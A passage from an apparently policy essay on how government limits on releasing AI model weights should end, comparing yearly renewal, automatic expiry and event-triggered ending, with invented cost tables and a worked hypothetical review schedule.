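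The figures also cover different periods. Some of the orders in the study presumably ended because the Cold War did, and officials have had no comparable reason to lift orders recently. Both figures can therefore be correct. The 4.1-year average measures how long secrecy lasted for inventions whose orders were lifted, and the 0.3% rate measures the chance that an order is lifted in any one year.

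An inventor would most like to know how likely a new order is to end within, say, five years, but neither figure shows this because the official totals don't track individual orders. A government that restricts model weights should publish when each limit began and ended, so that outsiders can calculate how likely a new limit is to end within a given time. It could do so without revealing anything dangerous about the models.

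### Renewal, expiry and events

A limit can end when an official declines to renew it, a fixed period runs out, or an event removes the reason for it.

Yearly renewal suits inventions that stay sensitive for decades, but a year is too long for a model that rivals may match in five months. If they did, the first review would come seven months after the limit had stopped protecting anyone. Shorter terms would help, but the patent record suggests that officials will renew almost anything if they only have to sign a form. Someone outside the reviewing agency should have to approve each renewal.

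**Automatic expiry** lets developers know in advance when they can publish. A start-up can give its investors a date, and customers can plan for the release, as they could under the Manhattan Institute's scheduled releases. But officials have to choose the date before they know when rivals will arrive or how quickly defenders will work. If the period is too short, the weights become public while networks are still vulnerable.

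If the limit is set to end when a particular event happens, it can end at the right time even if nobody could predict when that would be. The limit could end when someone else releases an equally hazardous open model or when the defences are complete, because in either case keeping it would offer little further protection.

An invented example shows the advantage. Suppose that an open rival is equally likely to appear after three, five or ten months, and that protection and withholding have the same values as before.

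| Rule | Average months of protection | Average months of cost | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after 5 months | 4.3 | 5 | $16 million |
| Ends after 12 months | 6 | 12 | $12 million |
| Ends when the rival appears | 6 | 6 | $24 million |

The third rule does best because it never ends withholding too early or continues it without benefit. If the reviewer took a month to confirm that the rival was equally capable, the average benefit would still be $22 million.

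DeepSeek's policy contains something like this rule, since it compares a model with the strongest open model at the time. If DeepSeek held back an L2 model and a rival then released a stronger open model, the held-back model would presumably fall to L1 on retesting. An equally strong rival wouldn't be enough, because L2 includes models that match the best open one. For the same reason, the hypothetical model would count as L2 in both hacking and biology, although its biology capabilities add almost no risk. A public rule should treat an equally strong open model as enough.

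To decide whether two models are equal, the reviewer should give altered versions of both the same list of attacks and also compare what they cost to run. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got further, but if the two had been equally capable, DeepSeek V4-Pro would have let criminals attack many more targets for the same money.

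The reviewer also needs to decide when defences are complete enough. If it waited for every hospital and small company, the limit would never end. A target such as the 80% described above avoids this but leaves some networks exposed. Governments could use the last weeks of the limit to help secure them.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Nobody can undo a release made too early, but a reviewer who has waited too long can let the developer publish at any time, although users can't get back the lost months. Waiting a little therefore makes sense when the evidence is evenly balanced, provided that something useful is likely to happen in the meantime. For example, another test might settle the question, or defenders might finish an important repair.

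Releasing a model will be just as irreversible next year as it is now, so an official who relies on that fact alone will never have to lift a limit. Each extension should therefore need a new reason. The reviewer should state what it expects to learn, or what it expects defenders to finish, by the next review date, and whether its previous prediction came true.

The right default also depends on the hazard. For most hacking abilities, which defenders can counter fairly quickly, the limit should lapse unless the reviewer justifies keeping it. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the limit should stay until an independent panel approves the release, even if an official misses a deadline. Regularly publishing the number of such models would make it harder for the panel to forget them.

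### Ending the limit on the invented model

For the hypothetical model, the reviewer could set an initial limit of three months. Each month, the reviewer would compare the model with the best open ones and test the sample of small-company networks. If the reviewer wanted more time, it would have to persuade a judge before the three months ended, and the weights would stay private until the judge ruled. Any extension would last at most three months.

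| What happens | When the limit ends |
|---|---|
| An open rival can carry out the same attacks after three months | In month 3 |
| The rival arrives after five months, as expected | In month 5, under one extension |
| No rival has appeared, but defenders reach the 80% target after four months | In month 4, under one extension |
| After six months there is no rival, and defenders have protected 60% of the sample and are still making progress | Later, if the judge grants another extension |
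| After six months there is no rival, and defenders have stopped making progress | In month 6, unless the reviewer shows that continued protection is worth more than it costs |

The last case is the most difficult. Ending the limit would expose networks that nobody has repaired, but continuing it would punish the developer and its users for other people's inaction. The government could first try to restart the repairs, for example by paying for them or requiring the makers of vulnerable products to provide them. If it isn't willing to do either, its claim that the danger justifies withholding the weights becomes much less convincing.

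Users and rival developers could help end the limit sooner by sending the reviewer evidence that an equivalent open model exists. The reviewer should have to answer within two weeks. If it didn't, the developer could go straight to the judge, who could end the limit without any other agency's agreement.
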